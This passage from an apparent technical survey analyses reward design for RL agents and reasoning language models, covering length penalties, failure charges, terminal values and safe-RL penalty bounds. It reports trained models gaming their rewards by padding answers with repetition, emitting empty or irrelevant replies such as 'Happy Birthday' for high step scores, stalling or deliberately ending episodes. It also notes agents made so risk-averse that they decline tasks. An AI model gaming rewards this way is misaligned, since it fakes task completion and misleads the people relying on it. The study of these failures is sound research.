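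None of these results compares the rule with applying the same length term to wrong answers too. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison. For each question, the model writes three full answers. The software then cuts each answer at three points and tells the model to answer immediately, which adds nine shorter attempts. A correct answer earns 0.9, good formatting earns 0.1, and a length bonus ranges from 0.05 for the longest correct answer in the group to 1.19 for the shortest. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

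| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| No length bonus | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Length bonus for correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| Length bonus for all answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

If the same formula covered wrong answers, the shortest attempt in a group could be wrong and still earn 0.1 + 1.19 = 1.29, more than the 1.05 for the longest correct one. One would expect this to teach the model to give quick wrong answers. Compared with giving the bonus only to correct answers, accuracy fell on all five benchmarks, but the answers became longer on all five. This supports leaving wrong answers out of the formula, but it doesn't show that the model learned to quit early.

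Han and colleagues attribute the result to conflicting signals. A bonus for short wrong answers makes them about as rewarding as long correct ones, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct answers. That could explain why the bonus did less to shorten answers, but not why they ended up longer than with no length bonus. Other runs in the same experiments suggest that length responded erratically to the settings. When Han and colleagues kept the bonus for correct answers only but raised its weight from 1 to 1.5, and the weight on accuracy from 0.9 to 1, the average answer also grew to 4,482 tokens. Part of the difference in the table may therefore have little to do with wrong answers. The comparison also covers only one small model.

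*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) criticizes a version of the rule that gives a correct answer 1 minus a length penalty and a wrong answer 0. It argues that naively combining the correctness reward with the length penalty often degrades performance. A small calculation shows one way the combination can go wrong. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.7 after their length penalties. In a group with two wrong answers, their advantages are about 1.23 and 0.74, so training reinforces both. In a group where all four answers are correct and score 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the longer answer has an advantage of −1. On easy questions, training can therefore push against a long correct answer as hard as against a mistake. The cap that Tan and colleagues put on advantages prevents this, but it also weakens the pressure to be brief.

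### Designs that charge wrong answers by length

Some recent designs do charge wrong answers for their length, and they disagree about whether long or short ones should cost more.

In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) penalize long wrong answers. They compare each answer's length with the average for its group. A correct answer gains up to 0.3 for being shorter than average and loses up to 0.3 for being longer. A wrong answer can lose the same amount but can't gain anything, so that short mistakes aren't rewarded. They use the group's average so that hard questions, which need longer answers, don't incur larger penalties overall. The Chinese company Moonshot had already penalized long wrong answers when training its 2025 model Kimi k1.5. Jiang and colleagues describe that penalty as scaled by the shortest and longest answers in the group, and object that it puts the same pressure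 on easy and hard questions.

The *ERR+* rule gives the model some reason to quit early. A wrong answer of average length or less scores 0.1. One that is a standard deviation longer than average scores about −0.04, while a correct answer of that length scores about 0.86. Carrying on to that length therefore raises the expected reward only if it gives the model a chance of success above 15%. This could rarely matter in the experiments, because Jiang and colleagues trained on GSM8K, where their smallest model already answered about 85% of questions correctly. When they used the length reward from the start, without the earlier training phase that their method normally includes, average accuracy was slightly lower than with plain outcome rewards (62.9% against 64.2%), and answers were about a quarter shorter. But they didn't test a version that exempts wrong answers from the length penalty,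 so their results don't show whether penalizing those answers helped.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, take the opposite view and penalise short wrong answers most. Under their cosine reward, named after the shape of its curve, correct answers always score higher than wrong ones, and short correct answers score higher than long correct ones. Among wrong answers, long ones score higher, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it is less likely to be right. A separate penalty applies to answers that exceed the length limit. In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, a plain reward for correctness let answers grow past that limit, and training accuracy eventually dropped to near zero. The cosine reward kept length and accuracy steadier and improved results on later tests.

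This reverses the incentive to quit, because a model that is likely to be wrong now earns more reward by writing more. With enough training, Yeo and colleagues' model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself, without learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which they took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. They had to add a penalty for repeated phrases. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, describes a gradual rise in length under the same kind of reward and interprets it as more thorough reasoning. That may be so, but padding would produce the same rise. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that models exploit rewards that favour length.

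Other developers have used the same idea. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes AutoThink, in which the reward for a wrong answer rises with its length to promote "comprehensive failure analysis". *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) gives very short wrong answers a reward of −1, explicitly to discourage "guessing and quitting". The reward stops rising once an answer reaches a target length, so the model gains nothing by padding it further.

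Another option is to vary the length term by question, as *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) does. The term applies to right and wrong answers alike. It is a penalty where shorter reasoning has proved more accurate, a bonus where longer reasoning has, and zero where there is no difference. This encourages a sensible length as long as the comparison for each question is reliable. However, the term is so large that, on a question with a length penalty, a correct answer of the maximum length scores 1 − 1 = 0, no more than an immediate wrong one.

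Each of these designs makes a failure's score depend on its length, which encourages the model to guess early if long failures are penalised, or to pad its answers if short ones are. Giving all failures the same score avoids both incentives, which is the best argument for withholding the length penalty from the whole failed answer. The experiments so far neither confirm nor refute this argument, because most of them change several things at once.

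### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Penalties can also be withheld within a single answer. A process reward model is a second network that scores each step of a written solution. Training usually credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, as in *DeepSeekMath*, so stopping early can raise the credit. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from real training. In a nine-step solution, the first three steps set out an approach, and their scores added up to 2.71. The other six carried it out but made mistakes, and their scores added up to −0.17, so stopping after the third step would have scored better than attempting the problem. The summed scores pushed the model towards setting out an approach and then stopping, which Cheng and colleagues call "only thinking, not solving".

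Min-form credit assignment, an alternative to summing step scores, values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. The return is that step's score for every step up to and including it, and zero for every later step. If four steps score 0.5, −0.8, −0.3 and −0.6, summing gives −0.3 for stopping after the second step and −1.2 for completing all four. Min-form gives −0.8 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by stopping after its worst mistake.

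This withholds penalties from the moment of failure, but it avoids the loophole in the running example because the bad step's score still counts. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight, which is far larger for low scores. At the setting they used in training, the fourth step's −0.6 would count as about −0.07, so later errors are still penalized slightly.

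The experiments covered three models and used about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. This happened even when a tenth of the problems had an outcome reward for correct final answers. With min-form, the same model reached 49.3% using step scores alone and 53.3% with the outcome reward on a tenth of the problems. An outcome reward on every problem gave 48.3%.

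The collapse and its repair are convincing evidence that summing step scores can be harmful. The evidence that the combination beats plain outcome rewards is weaker. For this model, 4.5 points of the 5-percentage-point lead came from a single benchmark of 40 problems. On the other two models, the combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

Min-form also gives the model another reason to stop early. Adding a step to a solution can lower its minimum score but never raise it, so the safest solution is a very short one. In every experiment that used step scores alone, the model eventually learned to exploit them (at around training step 270 in the main run). It began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues blame the process reward model, which scores each step without taking into account whether anything follows and gives these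 replies high scores. Both explanations fit, and both involve the lack of a reward for finishing the task. Adding the outcome reward to a tenth of the problems prevented the behaviour.

The way an algorithm calculates its baseline can also bring the problem back. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average score per step of the other answers, solutions with more steps lost more, so the model learned to write one very long step.

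### Are failed attempts then free to run on?

If wrong answers carry no length penalty, nothing in the reward discourages long, useless ones. The wasted compute matters because wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, as *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* found in its own training data.

However, a model that learns to be brief when it is correct seems to become briefer when it is wrong too. In Han and colleagues' experiments, adding the length bonus for correct answers cut the average length on the 2024 AIME from 9,822 tokens to 6,641. About two thirds of the answers were wrong both before and after, so the wrong answers probably became shorter too. This makes sense if a model can't be sure which of its answers are wrong while it is writing them. The effect might not occur in an agent that can clearly tell it has failed, such as a robot lying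 on its back.

The training algorithm may also punish failures unequally even when they all receive the same score. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. In a group with one success and three failures, each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. If a wrong answer has 500 tokens, each token's share is about −0.0012. If it has 5,000, each token's share is a tenth of that. Long wrong answers are therefore punished less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

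In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that this bias explains much of the growth in response length that other researchers have attributed to better reasoning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, the average length of wrong answers first fell and then rose substantially, while correct answers grew only slightly. When they trained only on the correct answers, correct and wrong answers stayed about equally long.

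Answers might grow longer even without this bias, because as a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones. The model trained only on correct answers is an imperfect control, because it improved less, reaching 54% accuracy against 71%. The bias also can't fully explain the longer answers in *DeepSeek-R1*, where accuracy rose steeply along with length. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that GRPO favours longer correct answers, but dividing by length favours shorter ones.

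The bias is easy to remove. According to Samineni and colleagues, a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by length. The algorithms used by Han and colleagues and by Tan, Gao and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, so this bias can't account for the unexpectedly long answers in Han and colleagues' comparison. A designer who wants all failures to count equally has to check the update rule as well as the reward.

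### An agent with nothing left to lose

A more serious worry is that if all failures score the same, the agent has no incentive to limit the damage when it fails. Once success is impossible, dropping a parcel in the road scores the same as taking it back to the depot. If a small chance of success remains, any gamble that improves it is worth taking, however reckless, because a bad failure scores no lower than a mild one. Min-form scoring has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since after one very bad step, milder errors barely lower the score.

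The argument for withholding penalties after failure applies to penalties for time and length, which the agent can avoid only by ending the attempt. A penalty for breaking something should still apply, because the agent can avoid it by being careful. *RLVP* makes a similar distinction between misconduct and lack of progress. With no penalties after failure, a language model answering a mathematics question would only waste text, but an agent that can delete files or move heavy objects could do more harm.

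Suppose the designer of the running example cancels the step penalty after step 5 but keeps a penalty of 5 for damage. If the agent can always avoid damage without losing reward, trying the 30% plan is still worth 2. If a clumsy agent causes damage in 40% of its failed attempts, the expected damage penalty is 0.7 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.4, and trying is worth 0.6. At 60%, the expected penalty is 2.1 and trying is worth −0.1, so the agent does better not to start. The figures are the same as for the original post-failure penalties, but here the designer may want the agent to refuse, because the damage is a real harm. Refusing is a problem mainly if practice would have taught the agent to be careful.

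## The case for charging failure itself

Withholding penalties reduces the penalty the agent accumulates by continuing. A designer can instead keep the step penalties and penalize the agent for stopping early. On this view, the fault in Irpan's room example was that the agent could leave without a penalty, and the remedy is to add one.

In the running example, suppose a plan succeeds with probability 0.3 but needs all 20 steps. Continuing to the deadline is worth 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so an agent that can quit without penalty will quit. A failure charge F is a single penalty for any episode that ends without success, whether the agent quits or runs out of time. With this charge, continuing is worth −1 − 0.7F and quitting is worth −F. The agent persists once 0.3F exceeds 1, so F must be more than about 3.3.

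In general, going on to the deadline beats quitting when

p(R + F) > cn.

The charge works like a larger prize, because only success avoids it. If the chance of success is zero, so is the left side, and the agent still stops. The charge must cover every unsuccessful ending. If it applied only to attempts that reached the deadline, it would give the agent another reason to quit before then.

A designer can also give an agent that quits the step penalties it would have received by staying. Quitting at the start then scores −4, so the agent chooses the −1 for continuing. An agent that quits at step 5 has already lost 1 point and loses another 3 on quitting, so every failed attempt scores −4 whenever it ends. This rule has no number to tune, and it works in a case where exempting failures from step penalties did not. With a step penalty of 0.6, a success at step 20 returns −2, which is worse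 than the 0 for an exempt failure but better than the −12 for a failure under this rule. The drawback is that the agent has no reason to abandon a hopeless attempt, because stopping early doesn't reduce its total penalty.

### When the agent can decline the task

So far the agent has had to take part. Suppose it can instead decline before the first step and receive a reward of 0. Starting the 20-step plan is worth pR − cn − (1 − p)F, so a larger failure charge F makes declining more attractive. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which each kind of agent attempts the plan.

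| Failure charge | Agent that pays the charge if it quits | Agent that may decline for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 3.3 | 30% | 55% |
| 10 | 20% | 70% |

A plan with an even chance of success is worth 1 without a charge for failure, so the agent takes it. With a charge of 3.3, the plan is worth about −0.7, so an agent that can decline it will.

Deducting the remaining penalties at the moment of failure has the same problem. The earlier plan has a 30% chance of working and otherwise fails for good at step 5. A success returns 9 and a failure returns −4, so starting is worth 2.7 − 2.8 = −0.1. This is the same value as when a failed agent had to wait out the remaining penalties, because the rule only combines those penalties into one deduction.

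The obvious fix is to penalize refusal as much as any other failure. The agent then attempts any task that it would have continued once started. Many training setups already do this, because the designer chooses the tasks and an agent that does nothing fails at the deadline. The rule is wrong when some tasks are impossible or dangerous and the agent should refuse them, which is why some developers reward language models for declining to answer.

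### How an ending enters the learning update

A bootstrapping algorithm updates its estimate V of a state's value after every step. It moves the estimate part of the way towards a target, r + γV(next), which is the latest reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Many algorithms also make the action more likely if the target was above the old estimate and less likely if it was below. When the next state is terminal, the software usually replaces V(next) with 0, so the target is r alone.

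In the running example without discounting, suppose an agent's plan has faltered at step 5 but still has a 20% chance of a rescue, and the agent estimates the value of its state at −1. Waiting one step brings a reward of −0.2 and leads to a state worth −0.8, so the target is −1 and training changes nothing. Quitting brings a reward of 0 and leads to a terminal state worth 0, so its target is 1 point above the estimate and training makes quitting more likely. With a failure charge of 10, staying is worth −1 − 0.8 × 10 = −9 and the target for quitting is −10, so training makes quitting less likely. The designer can enter the charge as a reward on the last step or as the value of the terminal state. The update is the same apart from a factor of γ.

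When rewards are mostly positive, a terminal value of zero already penalizes failure. A walking robot that falls loses its future rewards, so the designer may not need to add a separate penalty.

If a time limit is only a training convenience, the software should keep V(next) in the target at the cut-off. Pardo and colleagues explain that otherwise, if the agent can't observe how much time is left, the same state has a target of r when it comes just before the cut-off and r + γV(next) when it comes earlier. The value estimate then settles at an average of the two, which is wrong in both cases.

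They demonstrated this on a grid where each step costs 1 point and the limit is 200 steps. The algorithm learned from a store of past experience. When it treated cut-offs as terminal, its performance fell quickly as the store grew. When it kept the estimate for the next state, it learned much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference.

This distinction matters more when there is a failure charge. If an episode is cut off at step 1,000 only for convenience, a charge at that point would punish a robot for still walking. If the deadline is real, as in the running example, the charge should apply when time runs out, but the agent needs the remaining time as an input. Otherwise it can't distinguish a position with fifteen steps left from the same position with one.

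### Learning what an ending is worth

Choosing a value for the end of an episode is hardest when an algorithm learns the rewards, because the designer doesn't know in advance whether they will be positive or negative. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied imitation algorithms that train a network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a step came from an expert. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive and encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while another, log D, is always negative and encourages the agent to end it.

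Another version, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. But early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly end episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert.

To fix this, they learned a reward for the state after an episode ends. They added this state, marked with a flag, to the recorded episodes of both the expert and the agent, and the discriminator scored it like any other state. If the agent's episodes end where the expert's continue, the learned reward can act as a penalty for failure that no one had to set by hand. They also tried adding the sum of all future rewards from this state to the last step's reward, but training was much less stable.

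In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, as fast as possible. When the reward was always positive and defaulted to zero after the episode ended, the agent completely failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations. When the reward for ending was learned instead, the agent quickly learned to imitate them. This is evidence about agents that prolong an episode rather than quit early, but both problems have the same cause.

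A test on a one-legged hopper showed how strongly the default can shape behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 at every step, so the hopper received a constant positive reward until it fell. It reached about a third of the expert's score without any information about the expert. Although a remedy existed, Freire and colleagues still found biases in both directions in working software two years later.

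### Undervaluing every ending on purpose

A designer who can't learn the value of a terminal state can deliberately set it too low. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, argues that this is safer than setting it too high, which may lead the agent to repeat a failure forever. If the value is too low, the agent only keeps looking for something better.

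The method starts from the ordinary target, r + γV(next), as if the episode had continued, then subtracts an amount that depends on how abruptly it ended. The two measures of abruptness are the change in estimated value over the last step and the gap between the current estimate and the value of receiving the last reward forever. With γ = 0.99 and Kobayashi's settings, the deduction is about an eighth of their sum. If a robot arm has come to rest at its target, both measures should be near zero, and so should the deduction.

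Kobayashi tested this on a double pendulum that the agent must keep balanced. The original rewards are positive, and a second version subtracts 10 from each, making them all negative. The table gives average scores over 12 runs in one simulator for algorithms based on PPO and SAC, two widely used methods.

| Value given to the ending | PPO, positive rewards | PPO, negative rewards | SAC, positive rewards | SAC, negative rewards |
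|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 36 | 8,662 | 36 |
| Ordinary estimate | 1,031 | 61 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Deliberate underestimate | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

With negative rewards and the zero default, neither algorithm learned to balance. The SAC results show that much of the improvement can come from dropping the zero default, even without a deliberate underestimate. Scores varied widely between runs, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

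The physical test used a robot made of five motorised joints in a chain, hanging from a bar. It had to swing as widely as possible with all its joints moving together. An episode ended as a failure when any motor drew more than 1 ampere. The reward was always negative and took no account of current. With a final value of zero, the robot learned to trigger the failure as fast as possible. With the ordinary estimate, it kept failing because nothing in its rewards indicated the cause. It learned the swing only with the underestimate. Kobayashi ran just three trials of each method, but the methods produced qualitatively different behaviour.

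But the method also undervalues success. On a task where an arm moves its tip to a target, the PPO version with the underestimate scored −11.4 in one setting, compared with −8.6 for zero and −7.3 for the ordinary estimate. Kobayashi attributes this to excessive exploration, since the agent keeps searching after it has found a good ending. In the journal version, from March 2025, Kobayashi reports success on 20 of 24 combinations of task and reward design, against 10 of 24 for the zero default. That is a strong result for a method meant for people who don't want to tune their rewards.

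### How large the charge has to be

A designer who knows the prize, the step penalty and the deadline can calculate the charge F. If p is the lowest chance of success at which the agent should keep trying, F must exceed cn/p − R. With 20 steps left, this gives the 3.3 above for a 30% chance and 30 for a 10% chance. The required charge grows with the length of the task, and it grows quickly as the chance of success falls.

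Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for a charge that works whatever the task rewards are. They define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. The Minmax penalty is their name for the smallest penalty on unsafe endings that makes the best policy a safe one. They bound its size by

(R_max − R_min) × D / C.

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest average time any policy takes to reach an ending from any state. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of policies, one finds the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most. C is the smallest of these differences, excluding pairs that are equally safe in every state. If the formula gives a penalty milder than the worst ordinary reward, the worst ordinary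 reward replaces it.

The bound comes from comparing a riskier policy with a safer one. The riskier policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D more in rewards along the way, but in some state its probability of failure is higher by at least C. If the penalty times C is larger than that maximum gain, the extra risk lowers the expected return.

Their small example shows an agent quitting early. Every step carries a penalty of 1, the unsafe state is one step from the start, and the goal is two steps away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no higher than for any other step, the agent goes there because it is closer. If that penalty is above 2, the agent goes to the goal instead. If the last step towards the goal often fails, the penalty has to be larger, or the agent will choose the unsafe state to avoid being stuck.

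The bound guarantees safety but can be much larger than necessary. In the running example, single-step rewards range from −0.2 to 9.8, D is 20, and C is 0.3 for the plan with a 30% chance. The formula gives 10 × 20/0.3, or about 670, when 3.3 is enough. If the goal is close and carries a large prize, the agent may need no penalty at all, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues' statement that any penalty below the bound makes the agent unsafe can't be true of every task.

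D and C are hard to measure, so their algorithm tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. They tested this on a grid with lava, where reaching the goal earned 1, each step cost 0.1 and a quarter of the moves were random. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones led the agent to end episodes early in the lava and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced avoiding the lava and learning quickly well.

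They then tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Standard training and two methods that explicitly limit risk all produced short, risky routes with frequent collisions. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, although the robot received less reward. A fixed penalty of 1 was evidently too small here, unsurprisingly, because the task also rewarded the robot for each bit of progress.

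Later work has kept the idea and simplified it. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, use only the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values, which adds no settings to tune. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) caps the value of unsafe actions for agents trained on recorded data. The cap depends on the number of steps before failure and the range of rewards along the way, much as the Minmax bound depends on D and the reward range.

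Penalizing failure can still make an agent too cautious. The theorem concerns the safest policy, which need not be the most useful one. If declining a task counts as a safe ending, the safest policy is to decline everything. With a penalty of 670, the agent in the running example would need a 99% chance of success to prefer starting a task to refusing it without penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents become very risk-averse. Too large a penalty can also stop training from working. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), standard training earned the highest return with a penalty of 0.1 for violating a safety constraint, and did not converge with penalties above 1.

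Some researchers want the caution that a possible penalty produces. In *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) study an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes that a large loss is possible. After receiving high rewards for a while, it avoids unfamiliar strategies that could plausibly cause the loss. When the agent's predicted value drops below a threshold, a safe mentor takes over. They prove that the agent can still become capable through mentor-guided exploration that becomes less frequent over time. The mentor matters because an agent that only avoids possible losses cannot learn which unfamiliar actions are harmless.

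### Endings that deserve different charges

Real tasks can end badly in more than one way, and a single penalty may encourage the worst of them. Pardo and colleagues describe a car stuck in a slow queue. On each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 probability of causing a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

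With one step left and the exit one slot ahead, overtaking is worth 0.8 and staying in the queue 0.5. If the designer adds a charge F for every failure, overtaking is worth 0.8 − 0.2F and staying 0.5 − 0.5F, so the charge makes overtaking even more attractive. A charge K for collisions alone has the opposite effect, because it reduces the value of overtaking to 0.8 − 0.1K while staying is still worth 0.5. The agent therefore stays in the queue once K is above 3. A uniform charge increases the pressure to succeed by any means, so a designer who cares how the agent fails needs a separate charge for harm.

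Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, make a related objection to the learned reward of Kostrikov and colleagues. That reward has the same value in the state after the end, however the episode ended. With γ = 0.99, its discounted future sum is 99 times that value, which can outweigh whatever the discriminator learns about the last real step. An agent may then learn to end episodes as the expert does, but in a different way.

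They tested this on small grid worlds. In one, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. In another, the episode ended when the agent reached the goal or lava. In the tasks with several endings, agents trained with either their version of the learned end reward or the always-negative reward settled on poor policies.

Jena and colleagues got better results with log D − log(1 − D), the formula that Kostrikov and colleagues had criticised for encouraging early endings. Their argument for the formula assumes a discriminator that always rewards the expert's actions and penalises all others. Early in training the discriminator may penalise nearly everything the agent does, in which case the argument no longer applies. The experiments used only three random seeds, so they are stronger evidence that the objection is real than that the alternative is reliable.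 A designer could also keep the learned reward and flag successes and failures separately, but someone would have to label the endings.

When failures carry different penalties, the agent will choose the failure with the smallest one. This is useful if it leads a delivery robot to return a parcel instead of dropping it in the road, but harmful if quitting is penalized less than a real attempt that runs out of time. Penalties should therefore differ according to the damage done, not how long the agent tried.

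### Scoring wrong answers −1

The simplest way to penalize failure in a language model is to give wrong answers a negative score. *GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025) combines this penalty with a length reward. A correct answer scores e^(−0.05z), where z is how many standard deviations longer it is than the average correct answer in its group. A wrong answer scores −1, whatever its length.

Zhang and Zuo introduced the charge because training had made their models hasty. Average accuracy rose, but the share of questions that the model got right on every attempt tended to fall. This decline was faster with a length reward, but it also occurred without one. They blame the usual scoring, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, combined with a limit on length. A guess might earn 1, while an answer cut off by the limit earns 0. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, a guess with probability p of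 being right is worth about 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 50%. They conclude that the charge deters guessing.

The conclusion follows only if the model has some way to score 0. The formula covers only correct and incorrect answers, so an answer cut off by the limit presumably scores −1 too. Guessing then scores 2p higher on average than running out of space, compared with p higher before. The 50% threshold would matter if the model could decline for a score of 0, like the agent that can refuse a task.

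The case for penalising failure is weaker still in group-relative training. This method normalises scores within each group, so if successes score 1, scoring failures −1 instead of 0 doesn't change the advantages.

The penalty for wrong answers does matter when combined with the length reward. In a group with two wrong answers and two correct ones of different lengths, the shorter correct answer's advantage is about 0.20 higher than the longer one's if wrong answers score 0, but only about 0.10 higher if they score −1. The penalty roughly halves the pressure to be brief in mixed groups, but not in groups where every answer is correct.

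Zhang and Zuo added their changes one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter model. One change, reweighting, gives larger updates for correct answers to hard questions. The table shows accuracy and average length on two years of the AIME competition.

| Training | 2024 accuracy | 2024 tokens | 2025 accuracy | 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 6,990 | 29.2% | 7,113 |
| Length reward | 43.8% | 5,275 | 30.8% | 5,210 |
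| With reweighting added | 45.8% | 5,323 | 32.5% | 5,437 |
| With −1 for wrong answers added | 47.0% | 6,104 | 34.5% | 6,308 |

The penalty for wrong answers came with gains of 1.2 and 2.0 points, and answers grew by about 15%. Zhang and Zuo attribute this to a more careful model that uses more tokens to get the answer right. Weaker pressure to be brief would produce the same pattern. A run that kept the reward for wrong answers at 0 and halved the length term would help separate the two explanations, but they did not include one.

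## The case for changing the step rewards

Withholding penalties and adding a penalty for failure both leave the step penalty in place. A designer can instead change the step rewards so that continuing is never worth less than the 0 for ending the episode. The simplest way is to make every step reward zero or positive, the condition under which Martin and colleagues proved that their idealised agents avoid death. An agent with only a small chance of success then gains nothing by ending the episode early, though it may gain by never finishing the task.

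### Bonuses that make the agent stall

Suppose the designer of the running example replaces the step penalty of 0.2 with a bonus of 1 per step. Finishing at step 5 returns 10 + 5 = 15 and ends the episode, while idling until the deadline at step 20 returns 20, so the agent stalls. If it can delay the finishing move until the last step, its return is 30.

A smaller bonus helps only in part. If the agent must either finish at step 5 or give up the prize, it finishes as long as the bonus is below 10/15, or about 0.67 per step. If it can finish at any step, then without discounting, any positive bonus makes waiting worthwhile. Discounting makes waiting less attractive because it reduces the value of a delayed prize. With γ = 0.99, finishing now is worth 10 and finishing one step later is worth 9.9 plus the bonus, so the agent stalls only when the bonus is above 0.1.

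A bonus added to each step's reward can offset the penalty enough to prevent quitting without causing stalling, but the range of bonuses that work shrinks as the chance of rescue falls. For an agent at step 5 with a 20% chance of rescue and no discounting, any bonus between 0.067 and 0.2 works. The minimum rises to 0.133 at a 10% chance and 0.193 at a 1% chance. Only a bonus of exactly 0.2, which makes the step reward zero, works for every chance of rescue.

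Even when every step reward is zero, discounting can give the agent a reason to finish quickly. With γ = 0.99, success at step 5 is worth about 9.6 from the start, and success at step 20 about 8.3. Quitting is worth 0 at any time, so the agent has no reason to give up early. However, zero step rewards don't guide it towards the prize, which is why designers add nonzero ones.

Stalling can also occur when step rewards are negative. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a walking robot that receives its task reward at the end of the episode and penalties along the way, which are larger while it walks. Discounting reduces the weight of later penalties, so the robot gains by delaying the walk. If walking takes five steps with a 1-point penalty on each, and γ is 0.99, the discounted penalties total 4.9 points when the robot sets off at once and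 4.2 when it sets off 15 steps later. The task reward arrives at the same time either way. The designers added a separate penalty for stalling.

### Rewards that can have either sign

Jena and colleagues call an imitation-learning reward formula neutral if it can give both positive and negative rewards, as log D − log(1 − D) does. They argue that such a formula avoids survival bias and termination bias.

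In an ideal case, the agent receives a reward r for each action the expert would take and 0 for any other. If the agent follows the expert until it is one step from the goal, finishing earns one more r. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one, it earns 0, r, 0, r and so on, which is worth γr/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. This is more than r whenever γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, a usual setting, looping is worth about 50 times as much as finishing.

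Suppose a wrong action gives a reward of −r instead of 0. The loop then gives −r, r, −r, r and so on. The wrong steps roughly cancel the right ones, and the discounted sum is −r/(1 + γ). This sum is negative, so the agent does better by finishing than by looping. Ending the episode with a wrong action is also worse than taking the expert's action, because it gives −r instead of r.

Jena and colleagues tested the idea on five small grid worlds, using 1,000 recorded episodes from an expert agent. In two of the worlds, only reaching the goal ended the episode. The other three also had wrong endings: opening the wrong door, opening two doors in the wrong order, and touching lava. The table shows how often each kind of agent succeeded. The constant-penalty agent used the always-negative formula with an untrained discriminator, so it received no information about the expert.

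| Reward | Open room | Key and door | Four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant penalty | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the ending | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The always-positive agents ran until the time limit in every environment, which is survival bias. The constant penalty was enough to solve the open room because the goal was the only way out. With four doors, the agent under the same penalty went to the nearest one. That door should be the right one a quarter of the time, and the paper's text gives 25%, but its results table gives 38%.

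The advantage of neutral rewards over always-negative ones is less certain. Each figure comes from 60 attempts by agents from three training runs, so the gap between 97% and 93% on the four doors is about two attempts. The lava result, about 58 successes against 51, is slightly stronger evidence.

### Keeping a walking robot's reward above zero

The problem is harder for designers of walking robots, because they need many penalties. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot with nine reward terms. Two reward moving and turning at the commanded speed, and a third rewards longer steps. The other six penalise bouncing, rolling and pitching, joint motion, torque, abrupt changes in joint commands, and collisions. None of the nine penalises a fall, which ends the episode. An untrained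 robot gets little reward for its speed and incurs most of the penalties, so if the total is negative, it scores higher by falling over.

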